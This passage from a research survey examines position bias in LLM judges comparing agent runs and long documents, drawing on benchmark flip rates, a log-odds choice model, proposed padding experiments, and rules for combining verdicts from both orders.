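For deep-research runs, the closest work is *ArenaRL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on travel planning and open-ended research. Its judge reads two runs, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and scores each. The judge then scores them again in the opposite order, and the method adds each run's two scores. Ranking eight runs takes 14 comparisons, or 28 calls to the judge, so training produces many swap tests. But the main results cover how well the trained agents perform and don't include how often the two orders disagreed. The paper claims that adding the scores eliminates position bias, but that claim applies to the total and doesn't show how large the bias was before the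 scores were added.

Other systems compare runs without producing a swap result. To collect training data, *SWE-Trail* (2026) has a judge compare two continuations of the same coding run in shuffled order, which leaves no second verdict to compare with the first. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a model turns the screenshots and actions of several runs into written narratives, and a judge picks the best from narratives shown together in a single prompt. Four narratives can be ordered in 24 ways, so a two-way swap would cover only a small fraction of the possible orders.

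Plan-RewardBench and KC's software for damaged runs could both supply flip rates for agent runs, but neither has yet led to a published figure. Position bias may not always be small when the candidates are long. *PsychePass* (2026) describes substantial position bias in comparisons of whole counselling dialogues, which have multiple turns but involve no coding or tool use. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) directly measures position bias in judges that compare candidate solutions, which need not be full runs.

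Chi and colleagues have released 6,390 of their pairs, with both coding agents' runs and the users' votes. Another team could show each pair to a judge in both orders and count how often the verdict changes, without running any agents. This might underestimate the effect of order, because the dataset leaves out pairs that users called a tie and pairs with nearly identical code. A slight preference for one position would most easily decide the verdict in those pairs.

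## Benchmark evidence on length

Order might matter more when agent runs are longer, but the two most relevant benchmarks don't show whether it does. Plan-RewardBench reports how accuracy changes with the length of agent runs, but not how often verdicts flip when the order is swapped. LongJudgeBench does report flips, but it tests long documents instead of agent runs and doesn't break the results down by length.

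### The Plan-RewardBench curve

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested 21 evaluators on the benchmark's 1,171 pairs of runs. Fifteen compared the two runs in a single prompt, in both orders, and six were reward models that scored each run separately. Qwen-Plus, a pairwise judge, had the highest average accuracy across the seven task groups, at 69.96%. The best reward model averaged 69.21%.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell faster for the pairwise judges than for the pointwise models. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because two full transcripts double the text in the prompt. This is a plausible conjecture, which they could have tested by giving a judge one run plus enough filler to match the length of a pair.

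Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture. This table shows average accuracy by number of turns.

| Turns | LLM judges | Pointwise reward models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 3.4 points |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 4.5 points |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% | 7.0 points |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% | 6.4 points |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% | 13.8 points |

The pairwise judges' lead doubles on the longest runs, whereas it should disappear if reading two long runs at once were the main problem. Whether these judges do worse on long runs seems to depend on whether length is measured in turns or tokens. The two measures aren't interchangeable, since a single tool result can take up thousands of tokens.

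### How many pairs are that long?

The published tables give no count for the bin above 32,000 tokens, but they put an upper limit on it. The longest single input, including the tool list and the user's request, is 29,622 tokens, so the bin is presumably based on the combined length of both runs. Only error recovery and the harder versions of single-turn and multi-turn planning, three of the seven task groups, contain runs long enough to make such a pair.

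In these groups, the two inputs total about 9,000, 8,700 and 13,100 tokens on average. Given these averages, at most 172 pairs, or 15% of the benchmark, could exceed 32,000 tokens. The real number is probably much smaller, because the longest input in the two planning groups is just under 18,000 tokens. A pair there could exceed 32,000 only if both inputs were longer than 14,000, and the average inputs are about 4,300 and 6,500.

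The curve is unreliable at its most striking point because that bin is small. Suppose the bin holds 20 pairs, and a judge picks a run at random but keeps the same pick when the order changes. That judge would score 40% or lower about a quarter of the time, so some of the results below chance may be noise.

### What falling accuracy shows about order

A judge that always picks the same slot averages 50% accuracy, so a growing slot preference could pull accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. Apart from noise, a score below 50% means the judge picked the worse run in both orders more often than it picked the better run in both, or that ties and unreadable answers counted as errors.

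The mix of tasks may explain part of the drop. On the harder multi-turn planning tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.82% across all lengths, Gemini-3-Flash 47.53% and Llama-3.2-8B 36.23%. These tasks make up 6% of the benchmark but have the longest pairs on average, so they probably make up a larger share of the longest bin. If GPT-5 always named a winner, its score implies that, out of 73 pairs, it judged about six more wrongly in both orders than correctly in both.

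Wang, Hu and colleagues describe errors that could produce this result. Some judges rewarded an agent for completing a plan that the user had since changed, and some gave credit for retrying a failed call without fixing it. A judge that makes either mistake can prefer the wrong run regardless of the order in which the runs are shown.

The pointwise models also lost accuracy on longer inputs, even though they score one trajectory at a time, so length must cause some difficulty unrelated to order. Position bias may explain part of the steeper fall among pairwise judges, but we can't tell how much from the averages. Wang, Hu and colleagues collected verdicts in both orders, so they could calculate the flip rate for each length without running the judges again.

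### Swap results on long documents

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) published flip rates in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Documents in their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens, but the swap test covers only its two pairwise datasets, where the documents are shorter. One has 263 pairs of creative writing texts, which average about 3,500 tokens each. The other has 90 pairs of systematic reviews (reports that combine the findings of many medical studies), and each review averages about 4,800 tokens. AI research systems generated the reviews, but the judges compared the finished reviews rather than the runs that produced them.

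Professional writing evaluators provided the reference verdicts for the creative writing. For the reviews, eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology chose the more insightful report in each pair.

The table gives the flip rate for all eight judges and an estimate of how often each judge agreed with the human verdict in both orders. The estimate is the published accuracy minus half the flip rate, and it assumes there were no ties or failed judgements.

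| Judge | Creative writing: flip rate | Right in both orders | Systematic reviews: flip rate | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 50% | 33.3% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 12% | 48.9% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 30% | 55.6% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 27% | 45.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 37% | 38.9% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 53% | 37.8% | 36% |
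| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 54% | 21.1% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 51% | 23.3% | 42% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest flip rate on the systematic reviews. It picked the same slot in both orders for 50 of the 90 pairs, and its averaged accuracy was 41.1%. Without ties, it chose the same report in both orders on the other 40 pairs, agreeing with the annotators on 12 and disagreeing on 28, so position bias wasn't its only problem.

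The 13% is an estimate because it assumes no ties, although the annotators' combined verdict could be a tie, and because Chen and colleagues counted failed judgements as errors. For three judges (GLM-5.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B without thinking), the calculation for the reviews gives a number of pairs ending in a half, which is impossible, so the no-ties assumption must fail at least slightly for them. On creative writing, where the dataset excludes tied pairs, every estimate is a whole number.

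Reasoning before answering didn't make Qwen3-32B more stable. It flipped more often with thinking switched on, in both datasets.

These results provide little evidence that length increases the flip rate. The reviews are on average about a third longer than the creative texts, but the mean flip rate across the eight judges is almost the same, at 38.1% for reviews and 36.9% for creative texts. Five judges flipped more often on the reviews and three less often. Even a large gap would be hard to attribute to length, because the datasets also differ in subject, criteria and annotators.

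Chen and colleagues divided each dataset's items by length into four equal-sized groups and measured the accuracy of four judges in each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. It didn't fall on the creative texts, where some judges did better on the longer ones. The reviews showed no clear pattern. Chen and colleagues didn't publish flip rates for these groups, although they have the verdicts to calculate them.

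Comparisons with results on short answers provide weak evidence at best. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 28.8% of comparisons in Mikhailov and colleagues' multilingual test of chatbot responses, well below its rates of 48.9% and 78.7% here. But that test also asked about more concrete qualities, such as truthfulness, while a preference between two stories is largely a matter of taste. Shorter texts can produce unstable verdicts too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot responses containing advertising, and on average 31.4% of their verdicts changed when the order was swapped. This figure includes changes between a win and a tie, so the flip rate may be lower.

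### Why length might matter

Studies of how language models find information in long prompts suggest a possible mechanism. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with context windows (the most text a model can process at once) of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of a longer, irrelevant text and asked questions about the passage.

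When the input filled no more than half the context window, the models usually did better with the relevant passage at the start or end than in the middle. As the input grew beyond that, the advantage of the start faded, but the advantage of the end remained. On questions that only required finding a fact, accuracy at the start eventually fell below accuracy in the middle.

Veseli and colleagues also paired each of these questions with one that required reasoning from the same passage. When a model found the fact, its reasoning accuracy depended much less on where the passage was. This suggests that position mainly affects whether a model finds the information, rather than how well it reasons from it.

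In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors at different points in responses of different lengths. The accuracy of generative judges, which write out their verdicts, depended on both the position of the error and the length of the response. Classifiers, which output a score directly, were less sensitive to length.

*Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick the best answer to a programming question from a list. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 73.5% at 1,000 tokens to 44.5% at 16,000, and for some models the effect of answer order grew with length. However, the longer prompts also contained more answers, with about 100 wrong ones at 16,000 tokens, whereas a judge comparing two trajectories has only two candidates at any length.

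### What this predicts for two runs

In a pairwise prompt, the first run ends and the second begins roughly in the middle. An early mistake in a run is therefore near the start of the prompt if the run is in slot 1, and near the middle if it is in slot 2. A late mistake is near the middle in slot 1 and near the end in slot 2.

Suppose only one of the runs contains a mistake. Let *d₁* be the probability that the judge notices it when that run is in slot 1, and *d₂* the probability when it is in slot 2. If the judge notices the mistake, it picks the other run. If not, it picks a slot at random. The expected net slot preference is then:

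- net preference for the first slot = (d₂ − d₁) / 2

The result may seem backwards. A judge that reads the second run more reliably favours the first slot, because it catches more of the second run's mistakes. Combining this formula with the findings of Veseli and colleagues gives these predictions:

| Where the mistake is in the run | Favoured slot when the prompt fills up to half the window | Favoured slot near the window limit |
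|---|---|---|
| Early | Second | First, or neither |
| Late | First | First |

When one run contains an early mistake, the slot the judge favours can change as runs get longer. Suppose the judge notices the mistake 90% of the time in slot 1 and 70% of the time in slot 2, and picks at random when it misses it. Slot 2 then has a 10-point advantage. If longer runs reduce detection in slot 1 to 60% and leave slot 2 at 70%, slot 1 has a 5-point advantage instead.

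In the refund example, the mistake comes just before the closing message, so the judge should notice the 400-dollar refund more often when the run containing it is second. This would favour the first slot at any length. If the runs differ because one has something good that the other lacks, such as an extra check, all these predictions reverse. A benchmark that mixes early and late differences, or mistakes and merits, could therefore show almost no net preference even if position strongly affects individual pairs.

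Length could also amplify a judge's existing preference for one slot. Suppose the judge detects the mistake with the same probability *d* in either slot, and picks the first slot with probability *b* when it doesn't. The net preference for the first slot is (1 − d)(2b − 1). If *b* is 0.8 and longer trajectories reduce *d* from 0.9 to 0.5, the preference rises from 6 to 30 percentage points.

Even a judge with no slot preference (*b* = 0.5) would become less consistent. If its verdicts are independent, the same reduction in *d* raises the expected flip rate from 9.5% to 37.5%. However, repeating the comparison in the same order would change the winner just as often.

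The benchmarks probably don't reach the lengths where the advantage of the start disappears. Even the longest possible pair in Plan-RewardBench is under 47,000 tokens, about 37% of a 128,000-token window, and two systematic reviews of average length fill about 7% of that window. For judges with windows at least that large, a shift near the limit can't explain either Plan-RewardBench's drop above 32,000 tokens or GPT-5.2's 55.6% flip rate. The retrieval results also may not apply to judges, because Veseli and colleagues surrounded one relevant passage with irrelevant text, whereas both runs matter to a judge. Newer models may also use long prompts better than the ones they tested.

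### A padding experiment

A direct test would lengthen both runs while keeping the difference between them fixed. Starting with the refund pair, the experimenter could add the same irrelevant material to both runs, such as policy sections on shipping and gift cards, and leave the refund calls unchanged. Lengthening tool results is better for this than adding steps, because a judge may reasonably penalise an agent for unnecessary steps. KC's software instead adds steps to only one run, to test whether the judge prefers the longer one.

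Each pair would need versions of several lengths, from a few thousand tokens to nearly the judge's full context window. Recording length as a share of the window, as Veseli and colleagues did, would make it easier to compare judges. Moving the padding from before the refund call to after it shifts the mistake from late to early in the trajectory, so the same pair can test both rows of the table. A separate set of pairs should differ by a merit instead of a mistake.

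At each length, the judge would see every pair of trajectories in both orders, more than once per order. The experimenter should report accuracy, the flip rate, the repeat rate and the net slot preference. A simple comparison would need about 290 pairs at each length to detect a rise in the flip rate from 20% to 30% with 80% power. Using the same pairs at every length could reduce that number.

Two controls would help explain any effect:

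- Put the padding before both runs instead of inside them. If order effects grow just as much, the cause is probably the length of the prompt and not the length of the runs.
- Ask the judge separately how much each agent refunded, using the same prompt. If it reports both amounts correctly but its verdict still depends on order, a failure to find the evidence can't be the explanation.

Identical padding also makes the two runs more similar, because a smaller share of their text differs. Some pairs should therefore get irrelevant material that differs between the two runs but has the same length. If the flip rate rises with identical padding but not with different padding, similarity is a more likely cause than length.

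## Closely matched runs

Two runs can be closely matched in quality or in text. Two agents might fix the same bug in unrelated ways and produce equally good patches, so their runs match in quality but share few words. The refund runs share almost every word, but one is right and the other overpays. The order in which the judge sees the runs could decide the verdict in either case, but only in the refund case would a flipped verdict miss a real mistake.

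LLM judges may prefer one of two equally good runs. In the multilingual test by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five most accurate judges all gave the same verdict, and the human annotators a different one, in 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of these cases, the judges preferred one response where the annotators saw a tie. These five judges had almost no average preference for either slot, so order doesn't easily explain their agreement. They probably shared some other preference that the annotators didn't have.

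### A choice model with an order term

A simple model separates a judge's assessment of the runs from its preference for a slot. In this section, *d* is the judge's perceived advantage of run A over run B, and *b* is its preference for the first slot. (The padding formulas used these letters for other quantities.) Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0 means a 50% chance of picking A, 0.2 means 55% and 2 means 88%.

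- log-odds of picking A when A is first: d + b
- log-odds of picking A when A is second: d − b

A deterministic judge picks run A whenever the log-odds are above zero. If |d| is larger than |b|, the log-odds have the same sign in both orders, so the judge picks the same run twice. If |d| is smaller, the signs differ and its choice changes when the order is swapped.

If a judge answers with some randomness, the log-odds convert to probabilities through p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is d + b or d − b. The table uses this formula with b = 0.5 and assumes that the judgments are independent.

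| | d = 2 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A when A is first | 92.4% | 66.8% |
| Picks A when A is second | 81.8% | 42.6% |
| Winner changes after a swap | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| Winner changes on a repeat in the same order | 21.9% | 46.6% |
| Net preference for the first slot | 10.7 points | 24.3 points |
| Deterministic judge | Never flips | Always flips |

The flip rates come from adding the two ways in which the winner can change:

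- d = 2: 0.924 × 0.182 + 0.818 × 0.076 = 0.23
- d = 0.2: 0.668 × 0.574 + 0.426 × 0.332 = 0.525

The judge's underlying slot preference is the same in both columns. Its verdict flips more often on the close pair only because the smaller difference between the runs does less to offset that preference. Most of the rise from 23% to 52.5% is ordinary randomness, as the repeat rates show, but the net slot preference also more than doubles.

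Real judges seem closer to the deterministic case. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare answers from two Gemini models to 80 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times in a fixed order. All ten verdicts agreed on 76% to 93% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the order. So for most pairs, the rule comparing |d| with |b| is a better guide than the calculation that assumes independent draws.

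The rule also means that the flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge. If *d* is spread evenly between −4 and 4, a deterministic judge with b = 0.5 flips on 12.5% of pairs. If the pairs are closer, with *d* spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same judge flips on 50%.

### Estimating the order term

For one pair, *b* is half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders. But a judge that gives the same answer every time has infinite log-odds, so researchers pool many pairs. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate model a score and each judge its own *b*. The difference between two candidates' scores is *d*, and the scores and *b* values are fitted to make the recorded verdicts most probable.

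The study collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of short answers, showing each pair in both orders, and excluded ties from the fit. The estimates of *b* varied in size and sign, and broadly tracked how often each judge contradicted itself when the order was swapped.

The method can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees agent A before B, B before C, and A before C. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels all the quality scores and leaves *b*:

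- (A − B + b) + (B − C + b) − (A − C + b) = b

A pipeline that always shows the same reference version first and compares each new version with it has no such loop. Its data can't show whether the reference wins because it is better or because the judge favors the first slot, and adding more comparisons doesn't help.

DIAL scores each candidate model rather than each answer, so its *d* is an average gap that can miss when two answers from unequal models are close in quality. It also assumes that a judge's *b* is the same for every pair. When Cai and colleagues let *b* vary from pair to pair in simulations, with a standard deviation of up to 1, the typical error in a judge's estimated average *b* rose from 0.04 to 0.11, which is still small.

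However, *b* can change a lot between tasks. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted a similar model to 15 judges comparing short answers built from true and false statements. *BayesJudge*, which used text summaries, also fitted an order term for three of these judges. Positive values favour the first slot.

| Judge | Constructed answers (Xu and colleagues) | Summaries (*BayesJudge*) |
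|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Haiku had almost no preference on one task and a very strong one on the other. The two fits may not use exactly the same scale, but that can't explain this difference. Haiku was also among the five judges that contradicted themselves most often on chatbot answers in DIAL.

A capable judge can also have a large *b*. Xu and colleagues estimated +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, though from a single pool of 30 answers. At that value, a judge picks the first of two answers it considers equal about 80% of the time. Counting the wins Opus gave each answer still identified the five best answers in the pool. Opus had judged every pair in both orders, so its slot preference cancelled out of the totals.

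### Consistency and the quality gap

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether verdicts on close pairs flip more often. The December 2025 version covers 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 judgments. Judges compared either short answers to chatbot questions from MT-Bench or software design documents from DevBench. Each candidate model was compared with one fixed opponent, the model Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human author on DevBench.

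The quality gap is calculated from the judges' own verdicts. A candidate got one point for winning in both orders and half a point for a tie or an inconsistent result. The gap is the distance between its average score and one half. Plotting consistency against the average score gave a U-shaped curve, with the lowest consistency where candidate and opponent were about equal. The same shape appeared for every judge on MT-Bench, although many points lay far from the curve.

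Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If *W* is the share of pairs that the candidate wins in both orders and *L* the share that it loses in both, then:

- gap = |W − L| / 2 ≤ consistency / 2

A gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 80%. A gap of zero doesn't force consistency down, because a candidate could clearly win half the questions and clearly lose the rest. The dip in the middle is therefore a real finding, but its cause is less certain. The judge may flip more often on close pairs, but flips also make a pair look closer, since each one turns a win into half a point. Measuring the quality gap with human votes or automated tests would avoid this circularity.

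Shi and colleagues also used regression to compare the gap with other factors. The table, calculated from their published results, shows how much unexplained variation grows when the regression omits each factor. A dash means the final regression didn't include the factor.

| Omitted factor | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Favoured slot, MT-Bench | Favoured slot, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
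| Judge | 25% | 153% | 46% | 135% |
| Quality gap | 25% | 24% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Task | 2.5% | – | 7% | 2% |
| Candidate model | 3% | 3% | – | 1% |
| Answer length | 0.1% | 0.5% | – | 0.1% |

This fits the choice model fairly well. The quality gap affects how often the verdict flips, but the slot a judge favours depends mainly on the judge. Answer length had little effect, but the answers tested were far shorter than most agent runs.

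Chance doesn't explain the flips either. GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when Shi and colleagues repeated a sample of MT-Bench prompts with the responses in the same order, but its verdict stayed the same after a swap only 76% of the time.

### Newer judges

The main experiment used judges such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, so its percentages are out of date. An appendix adds newer open models but gives only their averages, not the curve. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, was consistent on 79% of MT-Bench pairs but only 12% of DevBench pairs, where it almost always favoured whichever response came second.

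There still seems to be no comparable curve for judges from 2025 or 2026. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) comes close, with four judges tested on JudgeBench, whose pairs have a verifiably correct answer. In the original order, the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change their verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. The lower figure may not mean that these pairs were harder, because a judge that flips is right in only one of the two orders, which would put its accuracy near 50% anyway if the correct answer came first about half the time.

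Mikhailov and colleagues' results suggest that equal quality alone isn't enough to produce a strong preference for one slot. Their annotators called a tie on 94.6% of safety judgments and 42.7% of relevance judgments, yet the LLM judges' preference for the first slot was strongest on relevance. The bias on safety may have stayed low because the judges could also call ties, which a judge that must name a winner can't do.

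### When most steps are the same

Shared steps might make a large difference between two agent runs look small. Suppose the judge weights every step equally, and the decisive step alone would give *d* = 4. In a run of *n* steps, *d* shrinks to 4/*n*. With *b* = 0.5, a deterministic judge then flips on any run longer than eight steps, even though the mistake is just as serious.

This is a hypothesis, and the opposite is also plausible. If all the other steps are identical, the judge has no other basis for a preference, so the one step that differs might stand out. For a judge that compares the runs step by step, d would stay at 4 however long the runs are.

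To test whether shared steps dilute the difference between runs, an experimenter could show the judge only the decisive steps and then the full runs, in both orders, and estimate *d* and *b* each time. If they do, *d* should be lower on the full runs while *b* stays about the same. A rise in *b* would instead suggest that longer prompts strengthen the slot preference. Flip rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

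Many judges answer so consistently on repeats that their log-odds cannot be estimated from a few answers. The experimenter could read the probabilities from the model where its provider exposes them, or vary the size of the mistake. In the refund example, the wrong amount could rise from $45 to $400. The verdict stops depending on order at the amount where the judge's perceived difference equals its slot preference. If that amount is higher in the full runs than in the shortened ones, *d* has fallen relative to *b*.

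### Identical and minimally edited candidates

Exact copies may be too easy a control, because a judge can recognise a copy without judging its quality. Zheng and colleagues found that judges always called a tie between two identical answers but showed strong position bias when comparing two separate answers from GPT-3.5. If the judge had to pick a winner between two copies, its choices would measure *b* directly, because *d* would be zero.

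Xu and colleagues kept the content the same and changed the style. When one of two answers contained extra authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information, GPT-4o-mini picked that answer every time, despite its strong preference for the second slot. The two answers were equally good, but *d* was larger than *b*. By contrast, the judge penalised obvious filler.

They later wrote 15 pieces of content in both a terse and an elaborate form and had four open models compare all the versions. Two versions of the same content don't differ in quality, so a judge's choice between them reflects only its preferences for style and position. The same design could work for agents. An experimenter could rewrite the messages in one run and leave its tool calls and results unchanged, so that any preference between the two versions must come from style or order.

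The effect of order has varied widely in tests where small edits changed the quality of short texts. Order changed few decisions in Byun and colleagues' test with edited explanations, but more than a third in KC's test with damaged English answers. The two tests' judges and questions differ too much to show how the size of an edit affects order bias.

### Are flips between equal runs harmless?

When a judge makes a single choice between two equally good runs, position bias does no harm. If two patches are equally good, for example, it makes no difference which one the developer keeps. Position bias is therefore less of a concern for single choices if judges flip mainly when the runs are about equally good.

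If the order is fixed across many comparisons, the same flips add up to a false result. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent are equally good, the old version always comes first, and the judge has b = 0.5. The old version then wins about 62 of every 100 comparisons. A standard significance test gives p = 0.02, so the developer would probably conclude that the new version is worse. With 400 comparisons, the old version wins about 249 to 151, which makes the false conclusion look more certain. With a deterministic judge, the old version would win every time.

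Cai and colleagues created this problem with real verdicts. For the five judges that contradicted themselves most often, they kept all the judgments in one order and discarded 95% of those in the other. Scores fitted without an order term then predicted human preferences much less accurately, while scores fitted with one predicted them about as well as before.

Comparisons between successive versions of an agent are especially vulnerable to order bias because most updates change little. In the AgentLens test of GLM-5.1 against itself, order changed which side led on one dimension.

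Another problem with the objection is that runs can be unequal even when the verdict flips. A flip shows only that the difference the judge perceives is smaller than its slot preference, which can also happen when the judge gives too little weight to a serious mistake, such as the wrong refund amount.

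## Swapping the order and averaging

Judging a pair of agent runs in both orders and averaging the results removes any preference for the first or second position, just as it does for short answers, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on length. The average can still be wrong, and this is more likely with long runs, since the judge can miss the same evidence in both orders.

### What the average removes

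On a single scale like the one in AgentLens, the developer reverses the sign of the second score before averaging so that both scores measure B's lead over A. With the effect *e* and the order residual *r* defined earlier, the average is ((r + e) − (r − e)) / 2 = e. Averaging removes the residual even if it differs from pair to pair or grows with the length of the runs.

Averaging log-odds cancels the slot preference in the same way, since the mean of d + b and d − b in the choice model is *d*. Averaging probabilities still favors the correct trajectory, but by a smaller margin. With d = 1 and b = 3, the judge picks A 98% of the time when A is first and 12% when A is second. The average is 55%, while a judge with the same opinion and no slot preference would pick A 73% of the time.

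A judge that decides entirely by slot gives the same score in both orders for every pair. The effect is then always zero, so every pair ends in a tie. Averaging removes the bias but leaves no information about which run is better. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the runs were equally good, so it helps to report the residuals too.

### What the average leaves in

The effect is the difference in quality that the judge perceives, which may not be the true difference. Suppose the two refund runs don't fit in the prompt, so the software cuts off the end of whichever comes second. A judge that saw both runs in full would put the 40-dollar run 4 points ahead. This judge also deducts 1 point from a run that looks unfinished.

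- **400-dollar run first:** The judge sees the wrong refund, but the 40-dollar run stops before its refund. The score is 4 − 1 = +3.
- **40-dollar run first:** The judge sees a correct run, then one that stops before the wrong refund. The score is −1.

The effect is 2 and the residual is 1. The penalty for looking unfinished applied once to each run, so it cancelled out in the average. The judge counted the mistake in only one order, so the average gives it half its proper weight. A judge that read both runs in full, saw a 2-point difference and slightly favoured the second slot would return the same two scores, so the scores alone aren't enough to detect this underweighting.

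More generally, let *d₁* and *d₂* again be the probabilities that the judge notices a mistake in slot 1 and in slot 2. If the mistake is worth *m* points, the expected penalty, averaged over the two orders, is *m*(*d₁* + *d₂*)/2. With probabilities of 90% and 70%, that is 80% of *m*.

If the refund call is in the middle of a long run and the judge overlooks the middle of both runs, both probabilities are zero. The judge then compares only the rest of the runs. If the agent that overpaid wrote a slightly warmer closing message, the judge may prefer its run in both orders, and averaging the two results would not change the outcome.

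The developer has to fix this before calling the judge. Cutting both runs to the same length stops the loss from depending on which slot a run is in, but the judge will see the missing evidence only if the shortened runs keep the steps on which they differ.

*ArenaRL*, the method for training travel and research agents, shows how this can happen. The paper lists tool calls among the judge's inputs, but not their results. In the refund example, such a judge would see both amounts but not the refund policy, unless an agent had quoted it, and swapping the runs wouldn't supply it. *PsychePass*, the work on counselling dialogues, also claims that swapping alone was not enough.

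### Four rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose a judge scores two runs, A and B, out of 10. When A is shown first, A leads 7 to 6. When B is shown first, B leads 8 to 6. Across both orders, A averages 6.5 and B averages 7, so B is ahead by half a point, while being shown first adds an average of 1.5 points to a run's score.

| Rule | Result for this pair | Calls | Result with a judge locked to one slot |
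|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | B wins by 0.5 | 2 | Every pair is a tie |
| Agree-or-tie | Tie | 2 | Every pair is a tie |
| Discard disagreements | No result | 2 | No data |
| One call in random order | A or B, with equal probability | 1 | A coin toss |

Averaging is the only rule that uses the size of each lead, which is an advantage if the judge's scores are precise enough for those sizes to be meaningful. With whole-number scores, the smallest possible lead after averaging the two orders is half a point. If each call's lead had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, a true half-point lead would be reversed after averaging about 24% of the time. Agree-or-tie is more cautious, but it also records a tie when one order shows a large lead and the other shows a tiny lead in the opposite direction.

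When the judge can only name a winner, the first two rules give the same result, because one win each averages to a tie. They can differ when the judge can also call ties. A win in one order and a tie in the other averages to a narrow win, but agree-or-tie records a tie. About 16% of comparisons in the multilingual test by Mikhailov and colleagues had this pattern.

A single call in random order is a poor way to judge one pair, but it can be the best choice for comparing two agents over a benchmark. Suppose the developer can afford 2*n* calls. Let *V* be the variance of the effect across pairs, *R²* the average squared residual and *N* the variance from the judge's own randomness. The variance of the benchmark average is then:

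- both orders on *n* pairs: (2V + N) / 2n
- one random order on 2*n* pairs: (V + R² + N) / 2n

The single call is more precise if R² is smaller than V, meaning order matters less than the differences between pairs. This assumes the extra pairs of runs already exist, since producing them may cost far more than judging them. Putting each agent first in exactly half the pairs is better still, because a constant slot preference then cancels completely.

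### What discarding does to the data

If the choice model is right, discarding flipped pairs mostly removes the closest ones, at least as the judge sees them.

This can make the judge look more accurate. With averaged accuracy *a* and flip rate *F*, and no ties, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is:

- accuracy after discarding = (a − F/2) / (1 − F)

A judge with 70% accuracy and a 40% flip rate is right in both orders on 50 of every 100 pairs and wrong in both on 10. If the developer discards the 40 pairs that flipped, they can report 83% accuracy for the same judge. In KC's English test with damaged short answers, accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 100%, because every error came from a pair that flipped. Discarding flipped pairs lowers the reported accuracy of a judge that scores below 50%. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the systematic reviews would fall from 41% to 30%.

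Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, left such pairs out of a ranking and published the counts. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, tests whether models can propose a research idea and an experiment that could refute it. Four models each wrote a short proposal for each of 200 groups of related papers, which gave 1,200 pairs of proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair in both orders.

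A pair entered the ranking only if the judge named the same winner in both orders. The other 250 pairs (20.8%) include any in which the judge called a tie, even in both orders, so 20.8% is only an upper limit on the flip rate. The table shows where the excluded pairs came from. The win rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Match-up | Pairs left out, of 200 | First model's win rate, counting these as ties | Win rate after discarding them |
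|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 63% | 70% |
| GLM-5 vs DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 vs GLM-5 | 39 | 87% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs GLM-5 | 39 | 81% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 vs DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 94% | 98% |

The two closest match-ups account for a third of all pairs but more than half of the excluded ones. Measuring closeness by the judge's own verdicts is circular, but three human annotators found the same pattern in a sample of 90 pairs. Their majority verdicts gave GPT-5.2 a win rate of 80.5% and Claude 77.5%, compared with 23.3% for GLM-5 and 21.4% for DeepSeek.

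Leaving these pairs out had little effect on the ranking, which was the same when Wang, Yuan and colleagues counted all 250 as ties. When they instead assigned the pairs in the least favourable way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each half could change. A developer choosing between GPT-5.2 and Claude would therefore want to see the 72 unresolved pairs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues object to averaging because a reversed verdict marks a comparison that the judge can't resolve, and the average erases this information. A developer can preserve it by keeping both verdicts alongside the average.

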